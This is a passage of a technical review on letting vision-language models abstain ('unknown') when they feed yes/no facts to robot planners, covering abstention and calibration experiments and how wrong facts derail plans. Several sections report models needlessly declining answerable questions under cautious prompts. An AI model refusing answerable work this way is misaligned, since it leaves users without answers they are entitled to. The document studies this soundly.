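| o4-mini, question only | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

The instruction turned most of GPT-5-mini's abstentions into errors without any further training. Assuming its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the additional answers were correct. The instruction changed very little for o4-mini, which already rarely abstained. The effect of forbidding "unknown" therefore depends heavily on how often the model would otherwise abstain.

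These were text questions about obscure facts, where a guess is almost always wrong. A random guess on a yes/no question is right half the time, so a forced choice about a cup should produce a smaller share of errors. But a robot that guesses gives up a useful alternative, because it can often move its camera, whereas a model without a search tool can't look up a date it has forgotten.

Stating the penalty in the prompt doesn't fully solve the problem either. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 this way with different penalties. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered. Newer models may be less overconfident, but an engineer who writes "answer only if you are 95% sure" still shouldn't assume that the answers will be right 95% of the time.

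The argument about scoring may apply more directly to the people who design robot systems. If a benchmark reports only the share of tasks completed, a robot that stops because it is unsure and a robot that breaks a glass both count as failures. A measure that also penalises long routes, like the one Zhao and colleagues use, lowers the score for every unnecessary look. Someone adjusting a prompt to raise these scores has a reason to forbid "unknown", even if that answer would be useful in a real kitchen. This is an inference from how the scores work, not a motive that Zhao and colleagues state.

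### When a forced choice does little harm

If the software reads the probabilities behind a forced "yes" or "no", it can apply the thresholds from the cost example and send the robot to look when the probability of "yes" is 0.7, whichever word the model wrote. With well-calibrated probabilities and a planner that can use them, banning "unknown" would add no loss in that example. Even if the planner stores only true and false, setting the threshold at 0.91 limits the loss from being unable to look to about 0.41 per question. If the software keeps only the text, that loss can reach almost 4.5, when the probability is just above one half.

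All of this depends on calibration. Suppose the model gives "nothing blocks the cup" a probability of 0.97, but only 80% of the statements it gives that probability are true. The software calculates an expected cost of 0.3 for "yes" and skips the look, but the real expected cost is 2. Azran and Keren acknowledge the same limit in their method, which collects the most probable states until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. That total matches the real chance of including the true state only if the model is well calibrated.

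There is some reason to doubt that a VLM's confidence will be well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues (2025) reproduce OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after its initial training on text and less so after reinforcement learning. They explain that the initial training objective pushes a model towards calibration and that later training may pull it away. GPT-4 is an old model and the test used no images, so the charts don't show how large the effect is in a current VLM.

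Another defence of the forced choice, that doubtful cases are rare, holds only if they are rare across a whole reading of the scene, not just for a single question. If 2% of answers are doubtful and the doubts are independent, a kitchen scene with 44 questions has a 59% chance of containing at least one. The true chance is probably lower because real doubts tend to cluster, as when one dark corner affects many facts. Many doubtful facts will also be irrelevant to the plan.

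Some errors are also much easier to correct than others, as the misread book and the hidden bowl described by Azran and colleagues show. The mistake about the book leads the robot to make one unnecessary trip to the shelf before it makes a new plan. In the other task, the robot keeps planning to drive to a bowl it can't see, and never finishes. Azran and colleagues add that replanning may be slow or impossible if the robot depends on a distant computer and has a poor connection.

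When an overcautious model may answer "unknown", the unnecessary looks it causes also add to the total cost. In the cost example, looking instead of acting on a "yes" at 0.7 lowers the expected cost by 2.5, and each unnecessary look adds 0.5. If the software reads only the text, forbidding "unknown" is better when allowing it would cause more than five unnecessary looks for every doubtful case of this kind. If a false "yes" cost 100 instead of 10, the threshold would be 59.

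## Experiments on abstention and calibration in vision-language models

Three experiments with VLMs come close to isolating the effect of a ban on "unknown", because they ask the same models the same questions with and without permission to abstain. Others vary how strongly the prompt encourages abstention, or measure how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. None of these experiments passes the answers to a robot's planner.

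### Adding "I'm not sure" to spatial questions

Zhao, Shah and colleagues tested the five models from their reasoning experiment, all versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with further training by reinforcement learning. They ran each model twice on the same multiple-choice questions from 3DSRBench, What's Up and three other spatial tests. In the second run, they added the option "I'm not sure" and told the model to choose it if it was unsure. The table gives averages over the five tests.

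| Model | Chose "I'm not sure" | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceR | 6.3% | −0.05 |
| Video-R1 | 5.4% | +0.9 |
| Vision-R1 | 0.6% | −1.2 |
| VLAA-Thinker | 4.7% | −1.4 |
| ViGoRL-Spatial | 8.1% | −0.5 |

SpaceR seems to have abstained mostly on questions it would otherwise have answered wrong. Without the option to abstain, it gets about 72% of these questions right, so abstaining on a random 6.3% of them should have lowered its accuracy by about 4.5 points, if an abstention counts as an error. The actual drop was 0.05 points, though the new prompt could also have kept the drop small by correcting other answers. Vision-R1 lost more accuracy than its few abstentions can explain, so the longer prompt must have turned some of its right answers into wrong ones.

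Offering "I'm not sure" as an answer did not protect the models from misleading text. When Zhao, Shah and colleagues started SpaceR's reasoning with a false statement, it chose that answer only 3.4% of the time, about half as often as without the statement. They conclude that the false text misleads the models rather than just making them uncertain.

Allowing models to abstain hurt performance only slightly in these tests, but every question had a correct answer among the options. The experiment therefore can't measure the benefit of abstaining when the image doesn't show the answer.

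### Yes, no or "I cannot tell"

Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added computer-generated fog to up to 1,000 everyday photographs, at eight densities, and drew a red box around one object in each. Five open models with two to five billion parameters answered questions such as "Is the object inside the red box a dog?", once with the object's correct name and once with a wrong one. In a separate run, the models could also choose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide".

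On clear images, the five models answered between 81% and 97% of the yes/no questions correctly. In the thickest fog, they all scored 50%. Three of them answered "no" to nearly every question, so they rejected almost all of the correct names along with the wrong ones.

In fog that limits visibility to about eight metres, four of the five models hardly used the option to abstain on yes/no questions. But they used it heavily when asked "What is the object inside the red box?" with four names to choose from.

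| Model | Yes/no accuracy without the option | Abstained on yes/no questions | Abstained on four-way questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 55 | 1 | 85 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 54 | 1 | 97 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 51 | 10 | 92 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54 | 9 | 95 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 50 | 100 | 100 |

Both kinds of question used the same images and boxes, so the first four models could select the option but mostly did not when "no" was available. A likely reason is that "no" can also mean "I don't see a dog there", which none of the four names can express. A planner would record "no" as false in either sense.

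SmolVLM2's abstentions carry little information, because it also abstained on 96% of the four-way questions about clear images. How often it abstained depended heavily on wording. When the third option read "I don't know", it abstained on only 4% of the same foggy yes/no questions. That wording also reduced Qwen3-VL-2B's abstention rate on four-way questions from 85% to 53%.

These are failures to abstain when abstention is allowed. They also limit the harm a ban could do, since it would directly affect at most a tenth of the first four models' yes/no answers at this fog density. All five models are very small, though, so larger ones may behave differently.

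*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models with up to 32 billion parameters on 300 yes/no questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in an image, and added "unknown" as a possible answer. With no image, six of the seven models never chose "unknown", and InternVL3-8B chose it 11% of the time. When heavy random noise covered the image, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" for 81% of the questions and Gemma-3-12B for 78%, while Qwen3-VL-8B still never chose it.

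Forbidding "unknown" would therefore have greatly affected two of these models on noisy images and had no effect on most of the others. When a black mask covered three-quarters of the image, which is closer than noise to one object hiding another, the same two models chose "unknown" only 5% and 9% of the time. These low rates were partly justified, because models limited to yes and no still answered 76% to 81% of the questions correctly with such a mask.

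### Telling models when to abstain

In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) tested much stronger models on 1,404 pairs of simulated physics scenes. Each pair has one case where the video shows the answer and one where the question can't be answered. In half of the pairs, the second video lacks the evidence, for example because a wall hides a collision or the video stops before tumbling dice come to rest. In the other half, the video stays the same but the question changes to one that can't be answered, such as a question about a ball of a colour that isn't there.

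Sixteen models answered in their own words. The standard prompt didn't mention abstention, and the guided prompt told the model to answer "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. Each cell gives the percentage with the standard prompt, then with the guided one.

| Model | Abstained when it should | Abstained when it should not | Right on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 → 83 | 1.5 → 4.2 | 72 → 72 |
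| GPT-5 Pro | 18 → 64 | 0.7 → 1.7 | 72 → 71 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 38 → 66 | 1.4 → 2.8 | 70 → 71 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 28 → 39 | 1.1 → 8.9 | 54 → 52 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43 → 76 | 2.8 → 25.6 | 47 → 46 |

A single instruction more than doubled correct abstentions for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, with almost no loss of accuracy. The two small models lost more accuracy, and Gemma declined a quarter of the questions it should have answered.

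Neither prompt forbids abstention, so the experiment measures only the effect of encouraging it. But if Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed a ban, it would have to guess in the 83% of unanswerable cases where it abstains under the guided prompt.

Pramono and colleagues combine the three columns into one score:

$$\text{PECS} = \text{accuracy} \times \max(0,\ \text{correct abstention rate} - \text{wrong abstention rate})$$

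A model scores 0 if it always abstains or never abstains. The best score was 0.292 with the standard prompt and 0.568 with the guided one.

A third prompt asked for structured output, with one field for the reason and one for the final answer. The rate of correct abstention changed by at most seven percentage points for fifteen of the sixteen models, but fell from 35% to 15% for LLaVA-Video-7B. Structured output alone rarely suppressed abstention in this test, where the answer field accepted any text.

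With the standard prompt, the typical model also abstained about four times as often when the question was faulty as when the video lacked the evidence. Robots mostly face missing evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model tested in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, the benchmark that tells models to abstain if the critical evidence is missing. It abstained in only 42.8% of the cases where it should have, and most others did so in fewer than 33%. These results and the standard-prompt results on TRAPSBench both show models failing to abstain when they are free to.

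### Signals inside the model

A model can fail to abstain because it doesn't detect that evidence is missing, or because it detects this and answers anyway. To tell these apart, Pramono and colleagues trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to separate answerable from unanswerable cases using only the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B, which are the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next.

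Pramono and colleagues measured the probe by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen unanswerable case a higher score than a randomly chosen answerable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A probe trained on one part of the benchmark and tested on another scored between 0.57 and 0.91. Training on hidden collisions and testing on videos that end early gave 0.76, and the reverse gave 0.88. The scores stayed similar when they limited the unanswerable cases to those in which the model had given a definite answer.

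These scores are somewhat optimistic, because Pramono and colleagues chose the best layer for each test after seeing the results. A probe could also be detecting the wall itself, rather than whether the model has registered that the wall hides the answer. The transfer to videos without a wall makes that explanation less likely.

They then took the average difference in hidden states between unanswerable and answerable cases and added it at one layer while Qwen3-VL-8B answered questions about clear, answerable videos. Abstentions rose from 11% to 54% with the guided prompt and from 0% to 1% with the standard prompt.

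For this model, the prompt largely determined whether an internal signal of missing evidence could affect the answer. That supports the concern about prompts that forbid "unknown", although the standard prompt here simply didn't mention abstention. The effect isn't universal, since adding the signal to LLaVA-Video-7B brought abstentions to about 50% with either prompt.

A model's written reasoning can also express doubt that its final answer leaves out. Pramono and colleagues found this in 24% of about a hundred definite answers they examined that the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL gave to unanswerable questions.

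Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, tried to use such signals to improve abstention. They trained no claim on the signals alone but used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found some features that were active when the model correctly abstained and others that were active when it correctly answered. While the model read the prompt, they strengthened three abstention features and weakened three answering features, making larger adjustments if the abstention features were already active.

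In one experiment, an older model, LLaVA 1.6 7B, was tested on UNK-VQA, a 2024 dataset of visual questions that includes unanswerable ones. Each question had "Unanswerable" among its options.

| Method | Right on answerable questions (%) | Abstained on unanswerable questions (%) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5 | 33.2 | 35.2 |
| Instruction to abstain if evidence is insufficient | 6.1 | 93.8 | 11.5 |
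| Threshold on the model's probability that its answer is true | 30.4 | 48.5 | 37.3 |
| Dr. No | 31.5 | 50.3 | 38.7 |

The harmonic mean is high only if both percentages are. Dr. No raised it by 3.5 points over the unchanged model and by 1.4 points over the threshold, which needs no access to hidden states. On a second benchmark, Dr. No did best when the question didn't fit the image. It handled 57.6% of paired answerable and unanswerable questions correctly in that case, compared with 54.9% for the best threshold. When the right answer was missing from the options, Dr. No scored 30.2% and the best threshold scored 41.3%. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no single internal signal governs abstention.

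### Declining questions the model can answer

The second row of that table shows the opposite failure. When given an instruction meant to make it more careful, LLaVA correctly answered only 6% of the answerable questions.

*When Safety Overrides Vision* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2026) tested three models on 2,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that told the model to abstain if the answer was uncertain, unsupported or not explicitly visible. Qwen3-VL-8B never abstained with the ordinary prompt, but with the cautious one it abstained on 32% of the open questions in VQA-v2 and 56% of the yes/no questions in POPE. On POPE, Phi-3-Vision's abstention rate rose from 6% to 36%, while LLaVA-v1.6's reached only 4%.

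Most of Qwen's abstentions on POPE were probably unnecessary. Lan and colleagues found that the same model answered 97% of their 300 POPE questions correctly when its only options were yes and no. For clear photographs of everyday objects, a forced choice would have worked much better with this model than the cautious prompt did.

Gupta and Chakraborty then looked for a difference in hidden states between answered and declined questions, and subtracted it while the model ran. Two measures from earlier research on selective question answering describe the outcome:

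$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{questions answered}}{\text{all questions}} \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{questions answered}}$$

The percentages below follow from the shares of correct, wrong and declined questions that Gupta and Chakraborty report.

| Model and test | Coverage, cautious prompt | Selective risk | Coverage after subtracting the signal | Selective risk |
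|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VQA-v2 | 68 | 7 | 91 | 11 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, POPE | 44 | 7 | 99 | 33 |
| LLaVA-v1.6, POPE | 96 | 15 | 99 | 13 |
| Phi-3-Vision, POPE | 64 | 14 | 90 | 6 |

For Phi-3-Vision, and for Qwen on VQA-v2, most of the recovered answers were right, which supports Gupta and Chakraborty's view that the models had the visual information but abstained anyway. Qwen's POPE result supports this view less well, because about half of the recovered answers were wrong. That is no better than guessing, even though the model can normally answer such questions. The intervention itself may have made those answers worse. Changing the prompt is simpler and appears to be safer.

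In text-only tests, simply offering a third option can cause needless abstention. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three low-cost language models on 1,000 logic problems, each with the correct answer "true" or "false". Adding "Unknown" as an option made the models abstain on 34.5% of the problems and lowered accuracy by 19.8 points. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect, and one model wrote that it would use the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty".

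When Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain and asked the declined questions again, the models got about 66% right. They take this as evidence that the models could answer and abstained out of habit. But a model that knew a third of the answers and guessed yes or no on the rest would get about 67%, so the abstentions seem to have mixed real uncertainty with excess caution. Since about 34% of the forced answers were wrong, Chow's rule favors forcing an answer if an abstention does more than about a third as much harm as an error.

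This experiment directly compares two answer options with three. The language models overused the third option on true/false questions and barely used it on multiple-choice ones. That is nearly the reverse of the result with foggy images, where the small VLMs ignored the third option on yes/no questions and used it heavily on multiple-choice ones. The questions may explain the reversal, since "unknown" is a natural answer to a logic problem and "no" is a natural answer about an object that isn't visible, but the models also differ. An engineer can't predict from either experiment how a particular model will use "unknown" for Inside or Blocking.

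Instructing a model to abstain also lowers accuracy by widely varying amounts. Hasanov and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-2B such an instruction for the mathematical parts of AbstentionBench, a text-only benchmark from 2025 that includes unanswerable questions. Correct abstentions rose from 71.0% to 82.4%, and accuracy on answerable problems fell by 3.8 points, compared with 31.4 points for LLaVA on UNK-VQA. According to Ling and colleagues, the AbstentionBench study reports that finetuning reduced abstention performance by 24%.

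### Adding abstention without losing correct answers

Adding abstention to a working system can make it lose answers it previously got right. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, points out that overall accuracy can hide these losses. CLIP-UP, an earlier method, lowered a model's accuracy by only 0.37 percentage points, but the model lost 62 correct answers and gained 41.

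Zhang therefore sets a budget for lost answers and looks for the most correct abstentions within it:

$$\text{maximise the correct abstention rate, subject to } L \le \varepsilon$$

Here L is the share of answerable questions that the model got right before the change and gets wrong after it, and ε is the budget. Zhang's method, ReFrain, leaves the model as it is and adds a check on its output:

1. A linear probe reads the model's scores for every possible first token and estimates whether the question is answerable.
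2. Using a separate set of labelled images, the software finds the strictest threshold that stays within the budget.
3. If a new question's estimate falls below the threshold, the software replaces the model's answer with "none of the above".

Zhang tested it on Qwen2.5-VL-3B after training the model to answer this kind of question. The test set had 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable questions, all with "none of the above" among the options.

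| Method | Correct abstention (%) | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before the change | 54.6 | | |
| ReFrain, budget of 0 | 61.9 | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, budget of 0.5% | 74.1 | 8 | 0 |
| CLIP-UP | 64.7 | 62 | 41 |
| Further training on examples of abstention | 87.5 | 140 | 33 |
| ReFrain's probe at its default threshold | 92.2 | 298 | 0 |

The same probe lost 0, 8 or 298 correct answers depending on the threshold. On a new set of diagrams, the probe lost none of the 912 answerable questions under either budget, and its rate of correct abstention was 66.1% under the larger one. A robot's designer could use the same approach to turn some forced answers into "unknown" outside the model, with a limit on unnecessary looks. The designer would need labelled images from similar rooms, and the probe would have to work for yes/no predicates, which Zhang did not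 test. SAVOR, a method that Zhang cites, instead includes calibration and abstention in the reward during reinforcement learning.

Dr. No and ReFrain are methods for making better use of abstention. All their tests include an option to abstain, so they don't measure the effect of a prompt that forbids abstaining.

### Measuring calibration

If software reads the probability behind a forced "yes" or "no", the main concern becomes calibration. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The experimenter sorts N answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

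$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where n<sub>b</sub> is the number of answers in bin b. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about whether cups are blocked. It gives 60 answers with 95% confidence and gets 48 of them right, or 80%. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right, or 60%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

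A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful confidence scores. A model that gave every answer 72% confidence and got 72% right would have an ECE of zero, but a robot couldn't use those scores to decide which answers to check. So researchers often also report AUROC, which here means the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one.

Fauzan and Surya measured the probability of the chosen answer and also asked the models to state their confidence as a number. The table shows average percentages for yes/no questions in the thickest fog.

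| Model | Accuracy | Confidence from token probabilities | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 50 | 92 | 40 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 50 | 79 | none that software could read |

ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so it is about 0.5 or more for the first three models. Reading the probabilities would not help a robot here. A model that answers "no" to everything with nearly 100% confidence puts the probability of Blocking near zero, far below the 9% threshold in the earlier cost example, even though it can't see the glass.

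On the four-way questions, Fauzan and Surya told two models to state low confidence if the image was too unclear, but this didn't help either. In the thickest fog, Qwen3-VL-2B was right 22% of the time and stated an average confidence of 96%.

Confidence was more useful when the image still contained some evidence. Qwen3-VL-2B's token probabilities separated right from wrong answers on four-way questions with an AUROC of 0.98 in light fog, where visibility was about 60 metres. The AUROC fell to 0.89 at about 16 metres and to 0.53, which is almost useless, at 2 metres. A robot designer who tested the model only on mildly degraded images would therefore get too favourable an impression of it. The five fog levels of ImageNet-C, a widely used set of image corruptions, correspond to visibility of 55 to 110 metres and hardly affected accuracy.

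Lan and colleagues found more encouraging results when they measured the difference between the log probabilities of "yes" and "no", which is zero when the two are equally likely. Blacking out the object moved this difference towards zero, even in many cases where the written answer stayed "yes". With no image at all, the difference was close to zero. However, the models in the fog experiment gave nearly all the probability to "no" when they received a plain grey image. Whether a missing object produces a probability near one half therefore seems to depend on the model, the question and how the evidence is missing, so an engineer has to test it for each system.

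*Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) measures calibration under forced choice. It uses constrained decoding to make Qwen3-VL-8B answer only "yes" or "no" to each of 13,077 questions about common ground in dialogues where two people have different maps.

| Input | ECE, all questions | ECE where the right answer is yes | ECE where the right answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue text only | 0.249 | 0.263 | 0.235 |
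| Text and both maps | 0.174 | 0.094 | 0.403 |

Adding the maps improved the overall figure but made the model's confidence much less accurate when the right answer was "no". This fits a model that leans towards "yes". However, even a perfectly calibrated model can score badly on the split figures. If 80% of statements are true and the model gives every one an 80% probability, its overall ECE is zero, but its ECE is 0.2 on the true statements and 0.8 on the false ones. The overall ECE of 0.174 is the better measure of calibration, and the split mainly shows where the errors fall. The experiment has no version with an "unknown" option, so it can't show whether the forced choice caused any of this.

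Vision-language models can also be highly confident in wrong answers when the question isn't yes/no and the image isn't poor. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) describes a model that counted four baseball players in a picture of three and gave "Four" a probability of 92%.

Asking a model to reason before it answers tends to make its token probabilities less reliable. *The Cost of Reasoning*, a 2026 study of several VLMs on general visual reasoning tests, reports that reasoning worsened the ECE of those probabilities in the large majority of cases. For one InternVL3 model on a visual mathematics test, ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200. This is consistent with Zhao, Shah and colleagues, who measured lower uncertainty when their models reasoned first.

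Reasoning had a different effect on agreement between repeated answers. This measure of confidence is the share of matching answers when the model gets the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. Reasoning improved its ECE in all sixteen combinations of model and test that allowed a comparison. With reasoning, it was the best-calibrated of three measures in thirteen of sixteen cases. Without reasoning, token probabilities were best in thirteen of sixteen. Repetition takes a lot of computation for a robot, though. Asking each of the 44 questions about the kitchen scene ten times would take 440 model calls for a single reading of the state.

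## How a wrong truth value makes a plan fail

If the model wrongly answers "yes" about a fact that an action requires, the planner allows the action and the robot attempts it, even though it can't work. A wrong "no" can rule out the only action that would have worked, and the task may then end before the robot moves.

### A wrong yes for NotBlocked

This worked example returns to the cup on the kitchen table, with a glass standing in the strip of table that the image cuts off. Zhao and colleagues don't report a failure like this one, but the steps below use the actions they define for the Spot robot.

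1. The software asks whether the cup is free of obstructions. The model sees none and answers "yes".
2. The software writes NotBlocked(cup) into the state.
3. Because the hand is empty, the state now meets both preconditions of MoveToHandView. The planner returns a two-step plan: make InHandView(cup) true, then pick up the cup.
4. The arm moves towards the cup. Its collision check stops it in front of the glass or, if the check fails, the arm knocks the glass over.
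5. The arm's camera doesn't show the cup. The software detects that InHandView(cup) is still false and calls the planner again.
6. If the arm has gone back to its starting position, the camera takes the same picture and the model gives the same answer. The planner then returns the same plan.

The failed movement doesn't show which fact was false. The arm may have stopped because of the glass or for another reason, or the model may have misread the new image. The software corrects only the fact it checked, InHandView(cup), which was already false before the arm moved. The state is therefore the same after the failure as before it.

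The robot can escape this loop by luck. If the arm stops where its camera can see the glass, the next answer about NotBlocked may be "no". But the arm may have already broken the glass by then.

### A wrong no for NotBlocked

Now suppose nothing stands in front of the cup, but a shadow leads the model to answer "no". All four actions that approach or view the cup require NotBlocked(cup). Unless some other action can make that fact true, the planner reports that no plan exists. The report is correct for the state the planner received, but an engineer who reads only the report will think the task is impossible.

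This error is hard to correct because the robot doesn't move. Without moving, it gets neither a new view of the cup nor a failed action that could reveal the mistake.

### The orange block and the open window

The two failed runs that Merler and colleagues describe match these two errors. In one, the model wrongly judged that the orange block was not at the top of its column, which is a false "no".

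In the block domain, one wrong answer can make a plan fail. The robot can move a block only if it is clear, and a covered block becomes clear only when the robot moves the block above it. Suppose the model wrongly answers that the orange block is not clear, but correctly answers that no block is on it. The planner then has no block to remove, so no sequence of moves can free the orange block.

In the household run, the goal was to have two windows open. One was already open, but the model answered "no" when asked whether it was. The action for opening a window requires it to be closed, so this "no" made an illegal action available, as the false "yes" for NotBlocked did. Merler and colleagues warn that such a run can repeat the action forever.

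Forbidding the robot to repeat a failed action would end the loop without completing the task. The state would still list the window as closed and the goal would still require it to be open, but the planner could no longer act on the window.

Errors about effects can cause the same kind of loop. If the model wrongly confirms that an action worked, the state will contain a false fact that a later action may depend on.

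### How often ViPlan's plans worked

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved at each difficulty level in the latest version of the ViPlan benchmark. Each figure is an average over five open models and four variants of the approach.

| Tasks | Grounding | Direct planning |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks, simple | 67 | 22 |
| Blocks, medium | 47 | 6 |
| Blocks, hard | 24 | 1 |
| **Blocks, all** | **46** | **9** |
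| Household, simple | 11 | 58 |
| Household, medium | 1 | 27 |
| Household, hard | 3 | 18 |
| **Household, all** | **5** | **34** |

Merler and colleagues also tested InternVL3.5 38B with every image replaced by a blank one and the text unchanged. Grounding fell from 83% to 0% on the block tasks and from 4% to 0% on the household tasks. Direct planning fell from 16% to 4% on the block tasks. On the household tasks it stayed at 24% overall, but rose from 44% to 64% on the simple ones and fell from 20% to 0% on the hard ones.

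This model's text input included the goal, the actions, the results of earlier attempts and information about objects out of view, so it could solve many simple household tasks without seeing the house. Someone who knows that a bowl is in a closed drawer can guess most of the steps for fetching it. The 34% for direct planning therefore partly measures common sense about households, which a grounding system can't use to fill in its yes/no answers.

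The 5% for grounding doesn't measure the harm from forbidding "unknown" either. The simulator supplies the hidden facts, so the test mostly leaves out the questions for which "unknown" would most often be the right answer. No version of the grounding method let the model abstain, so the benchmark has no results to compare with those from forced answers.

Azran and colleagues ran part of the household domain with GPT-4.1 and without the simulator's help, leaving out the task types on which their planning software sometimes never finished. Grounding solved 40% of simple tasks, 21% of medium ones and none of the hard ones, of which there were only nine. Direct planning solved 20%, 7% and 33%. In the original benchmark, direct planning with the same model had solved 88%, 52% and 36%. Losing the written information about hidden objects probably explains much of the drop on simple and medium tasks,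 though the two experiments also used different selections of tasks.

### How errors add up

A single ViPlan run can require up to 120 yes/no answers. If each answer is right with probability a, and the errors are independent, the chance that n answers contain no error is

$$P(\text{no error}) = a^n$$

The table applies this to one reading of the kitchen scene, with its 44 questions, and to a run with 120.

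| Accuracy of each answer | No error in 44 answers | No error in 120 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 64% | 30% |
| 98% | 41% | 9% |
| 95% | 10% | 0.2% |

The calculation explains why a model with high accuracy can be a poor source of facts for a planner, but it does not predict well how many tasks a system will solve. InternVL3.5 38B answered 98% of the questions in hard block tasks correctly. By this formula, a run with 120 answers would have a 9% chance of being error-free, but the model solved 60% of the tasks. If every error were fatal and independent, solving 60% would require an accuracy of 99.6%.

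Real errors cluster, which changes how many runs they affect. At 99% accuracy, 100 runs with 120 answers each contain 120 errors in total. About 30 runs have no errors if they are spread at random, but 90 have none if all the errors fall in ten runs in badly lit rooms.

Wrong answers cluster for several reasons. One misread stack of blocks can produce wrong answers to several questions about the same image, and a robot stuck in a loop can give the same wrong answer many times. Lighting can also affect one predicate more than others. *SkillWrapper* (2025), which describes a system that learns predicates for robot skills, reports that most planning failures in an experiment with a two-armed robot came from one of the twelve predicates in its learned model, whether a knife had peanut butter on it. The paper suggests lighting as the likely cause.

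Many errors also don't affect the plan. A model could get all of ViPlan's left and right questions wrong and still solve every block task. Comparing two models from the same family on the hard block tasks shows how much it can matter which answers are wrong. All figures are percentages.

| | InternVL3.5 38B | InternVL3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all questions | 98 | 98 |
| Accuracy on "clear" | 100 | 81 |
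| Accuracy on "on" | 95 | 98 |
| Accuracy on which column a block is in | 99 | 100 |
| Tasks solved | 60 | 8 |

The smaller model was slightly better at everything except "clear", but solved far fewer tasks. Every move requires the block to be clear, so an error about "clear" can make the planner allow an impossible move or rule out a possible one. An error about "on" matters less often, because it affects only what the planner expects a move to uncover. Some of the smaller model's errors on "clear" may result from its failures, since a stuck run can repeat a question the model gets wrong. Even so, a designer comparing the models by overall accuracy would have seen no difference.

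Azran and colleagues make a simplification like the one in the formula when they compare the safety of planning methods. For a system that plans from the single most probable state, they set the probability of an unsafe action at 1 minus the probability of that state. With 44 independent facts at 95% each, this comes to about 90%. But a wrong fact about the plate doesn't make it unsafe to reach for the cup, so their figure is better understood as an upper limit, and it holds only if the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

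### When checking and replanning repair an error

Replanning works well when an action fails and the failure is visible. In a demonstration of *DKPROMPT* on a real robot arm, a blue container slipped from the gripper on the way to a table. Before the robot tried to put the container down, the software asked the model whether it was in the robot's hand. The model answered "no", the software deleted the fact that the robot was holding it, and the new plan used another container. Later the robot failed to grasp a toy eggplant. The model answered that the toy was on the table and not in the robot's hand, so the robot tried again.

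A larger test with ViPlan's block tasks supports this. Merler and colleagues made each move fail with a probability of 10%. A hard task takes 8 to 15 moves, so the chance of at least one failure in a run is 57% to 79%. InternVL3.5 38B still solved 68% of the hard tasks, compared with 60% when moves never failed. The difference is only two tasks, so the failures probably didn't help, but the checks evidently caught most of them. A block that hasn't moved is easy to see, and this model recognizes block arrangements well.

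An effect check can also raise a false alarm. Suppose a gripper misses 10% of the time and the model judges the result correctly 95% of the time. The table shows what happens in 1,000 grasps.

| | Model reports success | Model reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| 900 successful grasps | 855 | 45 |
| 100 missed grasps | 5 | 95 |

The software would miss five failures, but 45 of its 140 alarms, about a third, would be false. In ViPlan, the system re-reads the full state after each alarm. In the kitchen scene, that takes 44 new answers, which at 95% accuracy would have a 10% chance of all being correct. A false alarm can therefore replace a correct state with a wrong one.

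The household tests by Azran and colleagues fit this pattern. On medium tasks, the grounding system's first plan was valid half the time, but the system completed only 21% of the tasks. On hard tasks, 22% of first plans were valid and the system completed none of the tasks. Later misreadings may have replaced good plans with bad ones, although movements in this simulator can also fail for physical reasons. The system called the planner 4.4 times on average on simple tasks and 10.3 times on hard ones. Azran and colleagues warn that a model's answers can change drastically from one image to the next, so a system that replans after every mismatch may never stop.

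### Asking again about the same view

Replanning can correct a misreading only if something in the model's input changes. In ViPlan, the same image and question produce the same answer. Adding some randomness would help little with a confident error, because a model that gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.99 would still repeat it 99 times in 100.

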